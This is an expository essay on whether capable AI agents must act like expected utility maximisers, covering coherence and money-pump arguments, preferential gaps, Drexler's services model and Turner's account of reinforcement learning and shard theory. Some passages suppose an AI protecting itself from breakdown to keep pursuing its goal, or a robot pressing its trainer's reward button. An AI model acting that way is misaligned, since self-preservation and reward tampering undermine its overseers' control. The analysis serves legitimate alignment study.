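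A belief that treats 100 yes-or-no features as independent needs only 100 probabilities, while an exact belief may need one for every combination of features. But this simplification can distort what the agent believes. Suppose two lights are either both on or both off, with equal probability. If the agent has to treat them as independent, it minimises free energy by being certain either that both are on or that both are off. Any other independent belief gives some probability to an impossible combination, which makes the divergence infinite.

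The active predictor represents its goal as a probability distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive. A creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. The agent prefers policies $\pi$ with a low score on

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t),$$

where $I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$ is the information that the observation $x_t$ is expected to provide about the hidden state $z_t$. With only the first sum, the agent would be an expected utility maximiser with utility $\sum_t \log g(x_t)$. If $g$ gives 20 degrees a probability of 0.9 and 15 degrees a probability of 0.1, for example, those observations have utilities of about −0.1 and −2.3.

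The second sum matters when the agent can gather information. In the problem with a tiger behind one of two doors, each report of the tiger's location is right 85 per cent of the time. The first report provides about 0.39 bits of information and the second about 0.21. A maximiser values these reports only because they help it choose a door later, so it has to plan far enough ahead to see how they help, which the scaled-down version of AIXI often couldn't do. An active predictor counts the information as a benefit straight away, but it will also give up some of what it wants for information it can never use.

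The model reduces the computation needed to form beliefs and recognise when to explore, but the agent still has to find the policy with the lowest score. Writing the goal as a probability distribution doesn't reduce the number of policies to compare. A practical active predictor therefore needs shortcuts in planning as well, and its behaviour will depend on them.

### How much closer to real machines

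*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests a demanding test for theories of bounded rationality. A working predictive theory would let researchers work out the results of some machine-learning experiments without running them. Logical induction is far from passing this test. It sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take.

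Bounded inductive rationality has the same weakness, since its guarantees concern the long run, without specifying how long that is. Both theories replace unlimited computation at each step with an unlimited number of steps. This is an improvement, because a computer program can meet their standards but not AIXI's. However, an engineer whose system has been running for a year can't use either theory to tell how close the system is to the behaviour they describe.

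Camara's theorem comes closer to a testable prediction. If a fast system appears to maximise expected utility over a very wide range of combined decisions, it should treat most of those decisions separately. If it accounts for how they interact, researchers should be able to find menus on which its choices are inconsistent. They could look for either pattern without knowing how the system works inside, but the theorem doesn't give the number of decisions they would have to combine before the pattern appeared.

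## Whether capable agents must behave like utility maximisers, 2010 to 2023

Camara proved that an agent with limited computation can sometimes do better by its own standards by breaking the axioms of expected utility. Much writing on AI risk relies on nearly the opposite claim, that an agent that breaks the axioms needlessly gives up things it values, so a sufficiently capable agent won't break them. Arguments for this claim are called coherence arguments, where coherence means the consistency among preferences or choices that expected utility theory requires. Philosophers had long used them to show how people ought to choose. Omohundro and Yudkowsky used them to predict how machines will choose, which needs more support because an agent may not choose as it ought to.

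### How inconsistent choosers lose money

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because the number assigned to onion would have to be greater than itself.

A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose a diner prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. A waiter then offers to change the pineapple for onion, and after that the onion for mushroom, both free of charge. The diner accepts both offers and ends up with the original slice and one cent less. If the diner would pay a cent for every change,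 each round would cost three cents, and $3 would last 100 rounds.

Circular preferences can come from rules that look sensible. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic with a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because the salary is so much higher, and pays the dean $20 to switch. The academic may then prefer a middle rank at $5,500, since the rank is higher and the salary nearly as good, and may prefer the full professorship to that for the same reason. If each switch costs $20, the academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

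Yudkowsky shows that the rates at which an agent trades goods have to be consistent too. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3, so no single exchange rate fits her choices.

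A hospital administrator who only wants to save lives might spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for one child and turn down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Buying the machine instead would have saved two more lives and $900,000. Once he can't save any more lives by reallocating money, he funds the options that cost less than some fixed amount per life and rejects those that cost more, except when an option costs more than he has left.

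Probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails. The two tickets cost $1.30 together and pay exactly $1 however the coin lands.

Each of these choosers follows a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect they care about and worse in none. Yudkowsky claims that if an agent avoids dominated strategies, we can view it as having consistent utilities and probabilities. On this as-if reading, the administrator need not have any price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, any price in between describes his choices equally well.

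Yudkowsky also accepted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he argued that we would not be able to see where a machine much more intelligent than us fell short, so it would look coherent to us. He gave a 75 per cent probability that an AI powerful enough to threaten human survival would have gone through strong, general optimisation, so he did not regard its coherence as guaranteed.

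The point about invisible mistakes is weaker than it looks, because the absence of visible errors doesn't reveal an agent's goal. A chess player who can't find any errors in a program's moves can predict that it will win only because they already know that its goal is to win.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2010 a contributor to an online forum described how to turn any program into a utility maximiser by putting it inside a wrapper. At each step the wrapper assigns a utility of 1 to the action the program has chosen and 0 to every other action, then performs the action with the highest utility. The contributor thought this was a strength of utility models, since one framework could cover every agent and allow comparisons between them. Others objected that the utilities can be assigned only after the program has chosen its action, so they cannot be used to predict it. The wrapped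 program even satisfies the literal reading, because it contains utilities and performs the action with the highest one, although the utilities do not affect which action the program chooses.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, used a similar construction in 2018 to criticise coherence arguments. His utility function gives an agent one point at every step where it does what its own policy prescribes. A commenter noticed that this fails if the agent's actions can end the game. Imagine a robot that twitches twice and then switches itself off, in a world that lasts ten steps. It scores 3 points. If it had stayed on at the third step, it would have lost that point but could have earned one at each of the remaining seven steps, for a total of 9. To repair the construction, we can score whole histories instead:

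$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent's policy could have produced history } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent's actual policy has an expected utility of 1, and no policy can do better. Every agent therefore maximises some utility function, whatever it does. AI Impacts accepts this point too.

Shah's main example was a robot that twitches at random. It maximises a function of this kind, and nobody can exploit it, because it doesn't trade. It also does none of the things that worry people about maximisers. A robot whose utility was the number of times it twitched would have a reason to protect itself, because it can't twitch after it breaks down. The robot driven by a random-number generator has no such reason, because if it breaks down on Tuesday, its utility function assigns 1 to a history in which that happens.

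He also considered the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in a world without chance. The axioms about lotteries would be irrelevant there, and the theorem would require only that the agent can rank outcomes consistently. He thought it would be strange if one could infer from a consistent ranking that an AI will try to take over the world, yet an AI that could predict everything would presumably be at least as dangerous as one that couldn't.

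Shah suggested treating the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Listing an agent's choice from every pair of 100 outcomes takes 4,950 entries, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking with 100 entries is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, yet if the agent obeys the axioms, 100 numbers are enough to describe its choices among them too. The theorem allows those numbers to be anything, and whether the agent is dangerous depends on what they are.

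The as-if reading fails on its own, since a description that fits every possible agent tells us nothing about any of them. This doesn't show that advanced AI will be harmless, and Shah thought people probably would build systems that pursue goals. But he argued that this is a claim about people and their methods, which mathematics can't establish. The argument for danger needs the premise that the AI cares about what happens in the world, because without it we can't use the mathematics of maximisation to predict how the AI is likely to act.

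### What counts as an outcome

In 2019, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined whether a better definition of outcomes could save the coherence argument. He considered a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if they care only about where they are, but if they care about the whole journey, they may have wanted a round trip.

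Outcomes could therefore be states of the world at a moment, or complete histories. Ngo found problems with both. If outcomes are histories, every sequence of actions is coherent, as Shah had shown. If they are momentary states, the theory excludes some reasonable goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read their book each year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether this has happened, since records can disappear or be false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song isn't satisfied with playing the last note while wrongly believing that they have played the rest.

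Ngo argued that we can explain any behaviour as coherent, even if preferences are over momentary states. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent. An observer can also attribute strange beliefs to the agent, so that a foolish action looks like the best one available. Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state, because a traveller who comes back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. Ngo concluded that formal coherence was no use for predicting behaviour in the real world. He preferred the informal notion of goal-directedness, which is roughly how well we can explain what a system does as steering towards some outcome.

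One participant in the debate suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if the difference would not matter to any designer, user or selection process. Nobody cares about an exact sequence of random twitches, so no utility function over these coarser outcomes would single one out. Ngo replied that this relies on facts about what people want and what selection processes favour, and that anyone who has those facts gains little from a coherence argument.

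I think Ngo's reply is too strong when there is an obvious resource at stake.

 

A bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and a biologist can ask whether it could have found more food with the same effort. Shah agreed that coherence theorems are informative in such a case, because the observer already knows what the bacterium needs and what it can waste. His criticism applies to the abstract argument, whose only premise is that a system is intelligent.

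The people who break the independence axiom in Allais's choices can escape the charge of inconsistency by the same route. They take a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but go for the larger prize once neither option is safe. Let $2,400 have a utility of 100, $2,500 a utility of 104, and nothing a utility of 0. In the choice without a sure prize, the larger prize is better, with an expected utility of $0.33 \times 104 = 34.32$ against $0.34 \times 100 = 34$. Now let "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" be a separate outcome with a utility of −50. The gamble in the other choice is then worth

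$$0.33 \times 104 + 0.66 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 50 = 99.82,$$

slightly less than the 100 of the sure thing. Both choices now maximise expected utility.

Philosophers call this move fine individuation, and they worry that it makes the axioms trivial, since one can always split outcomes further until any choice fits. With people, one remedy is to ask whether the difference matters to them, and a person may well say that they would regret losing a sure $2,400. The regret explanation also adds only one number to the utility function and applies to new cases, because someone who fears this regret should avoid other gambles when a sure prize is available. The twitching robot's utility function needs a new entry for every twitch and does not apply to any other behaviour.

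### Counting the bits

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Description length is a natural way to make that connection precise. Some systems' behaviour is much shorter to describe by stating a goal than by listing each move, and calling those systems maximisers is informative.

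A walker on a grid of 100 by 100 cells provides a simple case. In each cell it can move north, south, east or west. A policy specifies one of four moves for each of 10,000 cells, and it takes 2 bits to specify one of four moves, so an arbitrary policy takes

$$10{,}000 \times 2 = 20{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

A description of a walker that always takes a shortest route to a particular cell has to name the cell and include a planner, a program that works out the moves needed to reach a given goal. Naming the cell takes about 14 bits, because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ is the first power of two above 10,000. A simple planner might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, which brings the total to about 2,414 bits, roughly an eighth of the length of the table. The same planner works for every goal, so a second walker with a different destination adds only another 14 bits.

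Shah's construction has no such advantage. Its utility function has to contain the walker's move in every cell, so describing a policy this way takes the whole 20,000-bit table, plus a program to maximise the function. Very few policies have a short description of any kind. There are $2^{20{,}000}$ policies but fewer than $2^{19{,}900}$ descriptions shorter than 19,900 bits, so fewer than one policy in $10^{30}$ has a description more than 100 bits shorter than its table.

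A short description of the goal also predicts behaviour in situations that nobody has observed. If someone builds a wall across the walker's route, "reach this cell" predicts a detour, but the old table doesn't specify what the walker will do when its move is blocked.

Defenders of the coherence argument sometimes also argue that real machines must have short descriptions. A policy that specifies a separate response to every sequence of 300 yes-or-no observations has $2^{300}$ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so every real machine must produce its behaviour from something much shorter. But a short program isn't necessarily a short goal. "Twitch whenever the random-number generator outputs a 1" is a very short program, and attributing a goal to it adds nothing. Requiring a short description makes the claim that agents act as if they maximise utility non-trivial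 again, but it does not show that the claim is true of capable systems in general.

### A test for agents and devices

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this idea into a statistical test in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a *device* directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. An observer watches a system's behaviour $b$ and uses Bayes's rule to work out how likely it is that the system is an agent. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand,

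$$P(\text{agent} \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{agent}) + P(b \mid \text{device})}.$$

The test was tried on an object moving around a small grid world. In a simplified version on the 100 by 100 grid, a device is an arbitrary table in which each of the four moves is equally likely in every cell. An agent has one of the 10,000 cells as its goal, each equally likely, and chooses at random between equally good moves.

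The walker makes 20 moves, some north and some east, without ever turning back. The probability that a device would make exactly these moves is $4^{-20}$. An agent with a goal further to the north-east has two equally good moves at each step, so the probability is $2^{-20}$. Even if only one of the 10,000 cells fitted as a goal, the ratio would be

$$\frac{2^{-20} / 10{,}000}{4^{-20}} = \frac{2^{20}}{10{,}000} \approx 105,$$

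so the odds are at least 105 to 1 that the walker is an agent. A walker that moved completely at random would produce a path like this, without any reversal, only about four times in a million.

The result depends on which devices the observer considers. If the walker starts at the western edge and makes 20 moves due east, it could be an agent whose goal is one of the 80 cells ahead of it. The probability that an agent has such a goal is $80/10{,}000 = 0.008$. But a ball rolling east would make the same moves. If the observer gives half of the devices' probability to rules of the form "always move in the same direction", a device makes these moves with a probability of at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = 0.125$, and the odds are about 16 to 1 that the walker is a device. If the walker took a detour around a wall, the odds could favour an agent instead.

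The test lets evidence count against the as-if reading, and it allows for degrees. It can't establish the literal reading, since a device that looks up stored shortest routes would behave exactly like a planner. A practical version has to allow for mistakes, or a single wrong turn would rule out every goal. The more mistakes it allows, the longer the observer has to watch to distinguish the two explanations.

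### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that Shah had answered the wrong question, because coherence might make some behaviour more likely even though, as he had shown, it doesn't rule any out. Grace also argued that we can't tell whether an agent is coherent from its behaviour alone, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

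Her example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this the best possible result. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and only weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

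Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, but will probably settle the argument and drive off.

She lists three ways inconsistency could lead to change: the agent may notice the problem and correct it, its makers may correct it, or more consistent rivals may outcompete it. She expects the result to be a less conflicted version of the original agent. For example, an agent might buy red balls for 15 blue ones and sell them for 10, losing 5 blue balls each time. It is more likely to settle on a price of about 12 than to develop a preference for its exact sequence of past trades. The corrected agent wastes less, so it is also more effective at moving the world towards what it wants. More coherent agents should therefore tend to be more goal-directed.

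This is an argument for the limiting reading, and Grace does not claim it is conclusive. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. She also doubts that an inconsistent agent must, by its own standards, want to reform. The diner with circular preferences approves of every swap, and it isn't obvious why the lost cent should count for more than the three improvements. A commenter added that an agent might find it easier to block one particular money pump than to reorganise all its preferences. Camara's theorem is another reason for doubt.

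Ngo answered that nobody knows what it means for a real system to have inner preferences separate from its behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. He argued that one can prove theorems about health points, such as that more are always better, and that real people do have health, but that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. Another participant replied that a theory of health points would still be very useful for deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed and thought utilities helped economists in the same way, but he did not think they would help anyone understand how an AI's goals work internally.

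His objection is strongest against using the model to design or inspect a system. Grace's argument doesn't require a full theory of inner preferences. If a company finds that its assistant wastes money, it will try to fix the assistant, even if no one can say what the assistant prefers.

Shah replied that he and Grace mostly agreed. He accepted that a system that pursues its goals inconsistently may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. But he denied that a system must have goals just because it is intelligent. For example, an expert system (a program that answers questions from a store of knowledge) might become extremely capable without caring about anything. He thought it was at best questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything either. Grace agreed that the pressure probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals. How strong it is for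 other systems has to be measured, and researchers later tried to do this with language models.

### The missing theorem

The earlier debate mostly assumed that theorems connect incoherence with losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denied this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He attacked the claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, had described a similar result only as something "we might be able to prove", but other writers had treated it as proved. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them establishes the claim.

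| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that obey certain axioms match some expected utility function | They don't mention losses |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent is open to a sure loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability or it doesn't revise them by Bayes's rule | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
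| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It mentions neither losses nor preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that capable agents must behave like utility maximisers. Suppose the walker with the umbrella could take a sun hat instead, which gives a utility of 2 in rain and 6 in dry weather. The hat is not the best choice at any chance of rain. It is also dominated, because tossing a coin between taking the umbrella (5 in any weather) and leaving it (0 in rain, 10 in dry weather) has a higher expected utility in both rain (2.5) and dry weather (7.5). In this example, a choice is dominated exactly when no chance of rain would make it the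 best. But the argument starts from a utility for every result, so it can't show that capable agents must have such utilities.

Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, and Gustafsson's book gives one for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Thornley pointed out that these are philosophical arguments resting on assumptions about how agents behave, rather than theorems. He also noted that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, those three arguments lose their support.

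### Preferences with gaps

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent that always does something when it faces a choice can still have incomplete preferences, because it can choose arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent.

Thornley tests whether someone is indifferent between two options by making one slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. But a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This person has a *preferential gap*, which no utility function can represent. If the egg and the album had equal utilities, the extra dollar would make the person prefer the egg, and if their utilities differed, the person would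 have preferred one of them from the start.

We can picture an agent with gaps as a committee of two that acts only when both members agree. One member gives the egg 10 points and the album 4, the other reverses these scores, and both add a point for every dollar. The committee prefers more money to less, but both members prefer the egg to the album only if the egg comes with more than $6.

Gaps seem to expose an agent to a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The agent swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. It is willing to make each trade because it doesn't prefer what it gives up to what it gets. It ends up with the egg it started with and a dollar less.

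But the agent's preferences permit these swaps without requiring them. Thornley therefore proposed a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, the agent refuses to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The policy blocks every money pump of this kind.

He also proved that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Under these conditions, the agent will move to a later choice only if at least one result available there is no worse than anything it is giving up. Suppose the policy forbids a later option, Y, because it is worse than an option X that the agent turned down, and the only other option is Z. The policy would go against the agent's preferences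 only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But then both Y and Z would be worse than X, so the agent would not have moved to that choice.

So an agent can avoid dominated strategies even if its preferences have gaps and therefore can't be represented by a utility function. Thornley's argument is aimed at the as-if reading, and shows that a capable agent can avoid losses without satisfying that reading. It doesn't settle whether capable agents will have complete preferences for some other reason.

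### Objections to the blocking policy

One reader replied that Thornley's title was wrong and that rejecting completeness would take a stronger argument. Another objected that real agents don't know which trades are coming, just as chess players don't know their opponents' moves. Thornley had written that an agent without this knowledge can blame its losses on ignorance rather than on its preferences. That is a fair answer to whether preference gaps are irrational, but it helps less in predicting which agents will prosper, because a loss is equally harmful whatever caused it.

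Unpredictable offers can also make gaps expensive. Imagine that the committee receives one offer a day. Half of the offers would give the first member 3 points and cost the second 1 point, and the other half would do the reverse. If the members veto every offer that hurts one of them, neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept them all, each can expect

$$\tfrac12 \times 3 - \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1$$

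point per day. Both members prefer this arrangement, so an agent that can choose its policy in advance will adopt it. It then behaves as if it were maximising the sum of the two members' points.

A related objection is that the blocking policy may make the agent's preferences look complete. An agent might have a gap between a crate of apples and a crate of oranges that an extra dollar doesn't close. On Monday it has oranges and refuses to exchange them for apples and a dollar. On Tuesday it receives a crate of apples and may exchange it for oranges. If it keeps the apples, it ends up with one crate of each, whereas accepting both exchanges would have given it one crate of each and a dollar. If it knew on Monday what would happen on Tuesday, the policy therefore requires it to exchange the apples for oranges. An observer will conclude that it values oranges more than apples by at least a dollar.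 The more decisions the policy covers, the more closely the agent's choices resemble those of an agent with a single utility function.

The resemblance is limited because nothing in the agent's preferences determined that it would favour oranges, and on another occasion it might have favoured apples. An observer can fit a utility function to the whole series of choices afterwards, but could not have used one to predict Monday's choice.

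Gustafsson objects to policies of this kind because he holds that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still get, not on options that are already gone. Two people with identical preferences might each have to choose between the wedding album and the egg minus a dollar, when one of them gave up the egg a minute ago and the other never had it. They have the same options and the same future, yet the policy forbids only the first to take the egg minus a dollar. Gustafsson argues that if the choice is permissible for one of them, it should be permissible for both. An agent with preference gaps can then lose its dollar through a series of permissible choices, which suggests that its preferences are at fault.

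This is a serious argument about how one ought to choose, but it is weaker as a prediction. Designers can write a program that remembers which options it has turned down, and a training process might produce one, even if philosophers object to its reasons. The program's record of those options could become large over a long series of choices, but keeping it may be less work than deciding how every pair of outcomes compares.

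### Avoiding exploitation without maximising utility

Bales rejects the argument from exploitation even when its conclusion is only that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. The argument's premises are that an agent can be exploited unless it acts this way, and that advanced AI will avoid exploitation.

A money-pump argument shows at most that an inconsistent agent would lose in some possible series of trades. Deriving the axioms of expected utility theory from this requires assuming that the agent is safe from such losses in every possible series. Competition and training don't justify that assumption, because they only give an agent a reason to avoid losing much in the situations it is likely to meet.

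The diner with circular preferences could adopt a rule never to take back a slice they have given up. Starting with mushroom, they would pay a cent to swap it for pineapple and another to swap that for onion, then refuse to go back to mushroom. The rule limits their loss to two cents, even though their preferences are still circular and no utility function over toppings represents them.

The pressure towards consistency is also uneven. A program that trades currencies with thousands of partners a day will quickly lose money if its exchange rates are inconsistent, so its owners will find the mistake and correct it. The same program could have inconsistent preferences about how to word its reports, and nobody would gain anything by exploiting them.

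## Whether the model fits systems made by machine learning, 2019 to 2026

Arguments from exploitation are meant to show how a capable agent would behave, whatever is inside it. Researchers can also test the utility-maximiser model by examining how engineers build AI systems and what the finished networks contain. Loosemore had already complained in 2014 that the model described an architecture nobody used. From 2019, other critics made that complaint more precise, and experimenters began to test parts of it.

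### AI as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that the rational-agent model brings in biological assumptions. He pointed out that the model began as an idealised picture of a human decision-maker. Theorists removed human values and limits but kept a mind in charge of a single individual. Software need not exist continuously, learn from its own experience and look after itself as an animal must, because a company can train it on data from millions of sources, start a copy when a request arrives, and later replace it with a better version.

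He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a task. His main example was machine translation. A very good translator needs to know about sport, medicine and human motives, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Making it more intelligent improves the translation without giving it a use for extra computers or a reason to stay switched on. AI services can also help develop new services, so AI technology can improve rapidly without any system rewriting itself.

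Drexler accepted that a single service might satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but he thought this showed very little. Any system that acts only once satisfies them, because there is no second action that could be inconsistent with the first.

Drexler also denied that a group of rational agents must act like a single agent. Suppose two services share a computer, and each can run a heavy job that raises its own utility by 3 and lowers the other's by 5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both run their jobs and each ends up with $3 - 5 = -2$, although each would have got 0 if neither job had run. If a group utility function rises whenever both services do better, this outcome can't maximise it. He thought rivalry between services could even be useful, for instance if one proposes plans and another looks for faults in them.

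One reader objected that sufficiently rational agents would find a way to cooperate. Some might, but Drexler claimed only that a group need not maximise a single function, and one example of a group that doesn't is enough to support that. He also accepted that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that good services would make such an agent easier to build. His report therefore shows that very capable AI doesn't have to be built as a literal utility maximiser, though whether people would choose another design depends partly on what they want to buy.

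### The demand for agents

Critics replied that users and markets would favour agents, because a service that only suggests a plan leaves somebody to carry it out, and every human approval takes time. One reviewer guessed that having people check each subtask in an AI-run search for a cancer cure would delay the cure by between hours and months, which he thought most people would accept. A commenter answered that stock trading is different, because programs already trade far faster than anyone can supervise.

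Drexler reconsidered his report in 2023. He had expected separate systems for separate jobs, but a single large language model could translate, summarise and write code. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. He still thought the services picture fitted. Language models had learned mostly from text that people had written, without acting in the world, and developers adapted them to particular jobs through prompts and further training. He worried that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could also play the part of a power-seeking AI, whether or not any theory of rationality recommended it.

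The critics turned out to be right about demand. Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code take an instruction to repair a program, then read files, change the code and run tests over many steps without asking for approval at each one. But they are built in a way that is closer to what Drexler described. The company trains a model centrally, starts a copy for each job, and uses ordinary software to give it access to tools. An "agent" in this commercial sense acts over many steps, but it doesn't have to rank all possible futures.

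Longer jobs weaken Drexler's argument about bounded tasks. A translation system gains nothing from still running next week, but an agent with a week-long project would benefit from running at least until the project ends, if it plans for the result. How such an agent selects its actions depends on its training.

### What a reward does to a network

Reinforcement learning looks like the most natural home for the utility-maximiser model, because its training objective is itself a maximisation. For a language model, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the standard aim, which is to find the parameters that make the average reward as high as possible. Written as a sum, that average is

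$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} d(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

Here $d(x)$ is the probability that training presents question $x$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to it, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The maximum is over these parameters, so the training procedure searches for high reward. The formula does not require the model to contain $R$ or to compare answers by it.

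Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had earlier proved theorems about power-seeking, built an argument on this in 2022. He considered policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters after each attempt. In the simplest of them, if the system took action $a$ in situation $s$ and received reward $R$, the change is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The reward and a step size $\alpha$ that the programmer sets determine how far to move in that direction.

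Suppose a cleaning robot has three options. It picks up rubbish with probability 0.40, wanders about with probability 0.59, and presses its trainer's reward button with probability 0.01. The network keeps a score for each action, and the probabilities are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. The robot happens to pick up some rubbish and gets a reward of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the rule raises the score for picking up rubbish by $1 - 0.40 = 0.60$ and lowers the other two by their own probabilities, 0.59 and 0.01. The new probabilities are

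$$0.68 \text{ (rubbish)}, \quad 0.31 \text{ (wandering)}, \quad 0.009 \text{ (button)}.$$

Suppose that pressing the button would have given a reward of 10. A maximiser that knew this would have pressed it. But the number 10 doesn't appear in the update, because the robot didn't press the button. The update only strengthened whatever computation led the robot to pick up rubbish.

Turner concluded that we shouldn't expect a trained system to pursue its reward for its own sake. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, its training has already given it habits and aims concerned with rubbish. It may have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to go on pressing it instead of cleaning. Drexler had similarly warned against confusing reward with utility. He noted that researchers who trained a single system on many Atari games had to keep rescaling the games'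 rewards to make learning work, which would make no sense if the rewards measured how good the outcomes were.

The conclusion depends heavily on what the robot tries during training. If it presses the button, the score for pressing increases by $10 \times 0.99 = 9.9$, and the probability of pressing it again rises above 0.999. Turner's advice was to keep the button out of reach until the system can foresee what pressing it would do. Some theorems guarantee convergence on the reward-maximising policy, but they typically require the system to try every action repeatedly, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

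### Many drives instead of one goal

Turner and Quintin Pope developed a more constructive account, called shard theory. A *shard* is a piece of decision-making that reinforcement has built and that particular situations activate. The cleaning robot might have one shard that steers it towards rubbish it can see, another that keeps it away from stairs, and a third that returns it to its charger. The robot's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strongly. A utility function fitted to its choices in one room may therefore fail to predict its choices in the next, where the same options activate different shards.

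A small experiment supports this view. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Turner and colleagues, examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly redirect the network by changing them. The network is better described as having two drives that depend on conditions than as having a single goal of reaching either the cheese or the corner.

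One reply is that conflicting drives are wasteful, so a system that can plan might reconcile its shards through an arrangement like that of the two-member committee, which did better after giving up its vetoes. This would support the limiting reading, but the resulting utility function would come from the shards and could differ greatly from the reward.

Shard theory doesn't specify how many shards a system has or how strong each one will be in a new situation. An observer can therefore explain almost any action by adding another shard, just as a defender of utility functions can explain it by adding another outcome. The maze experiment avoids this problem because the researchers found part of the mechanism and intervened on it to change the behaviour.

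### Training that does make reward a target

Some critics thought Turner's argument covered too few systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through future moves for the one with the best estimated result, so it optimises while it plays as well as during training. Turner had excluded programs that plan this way from his main claim.

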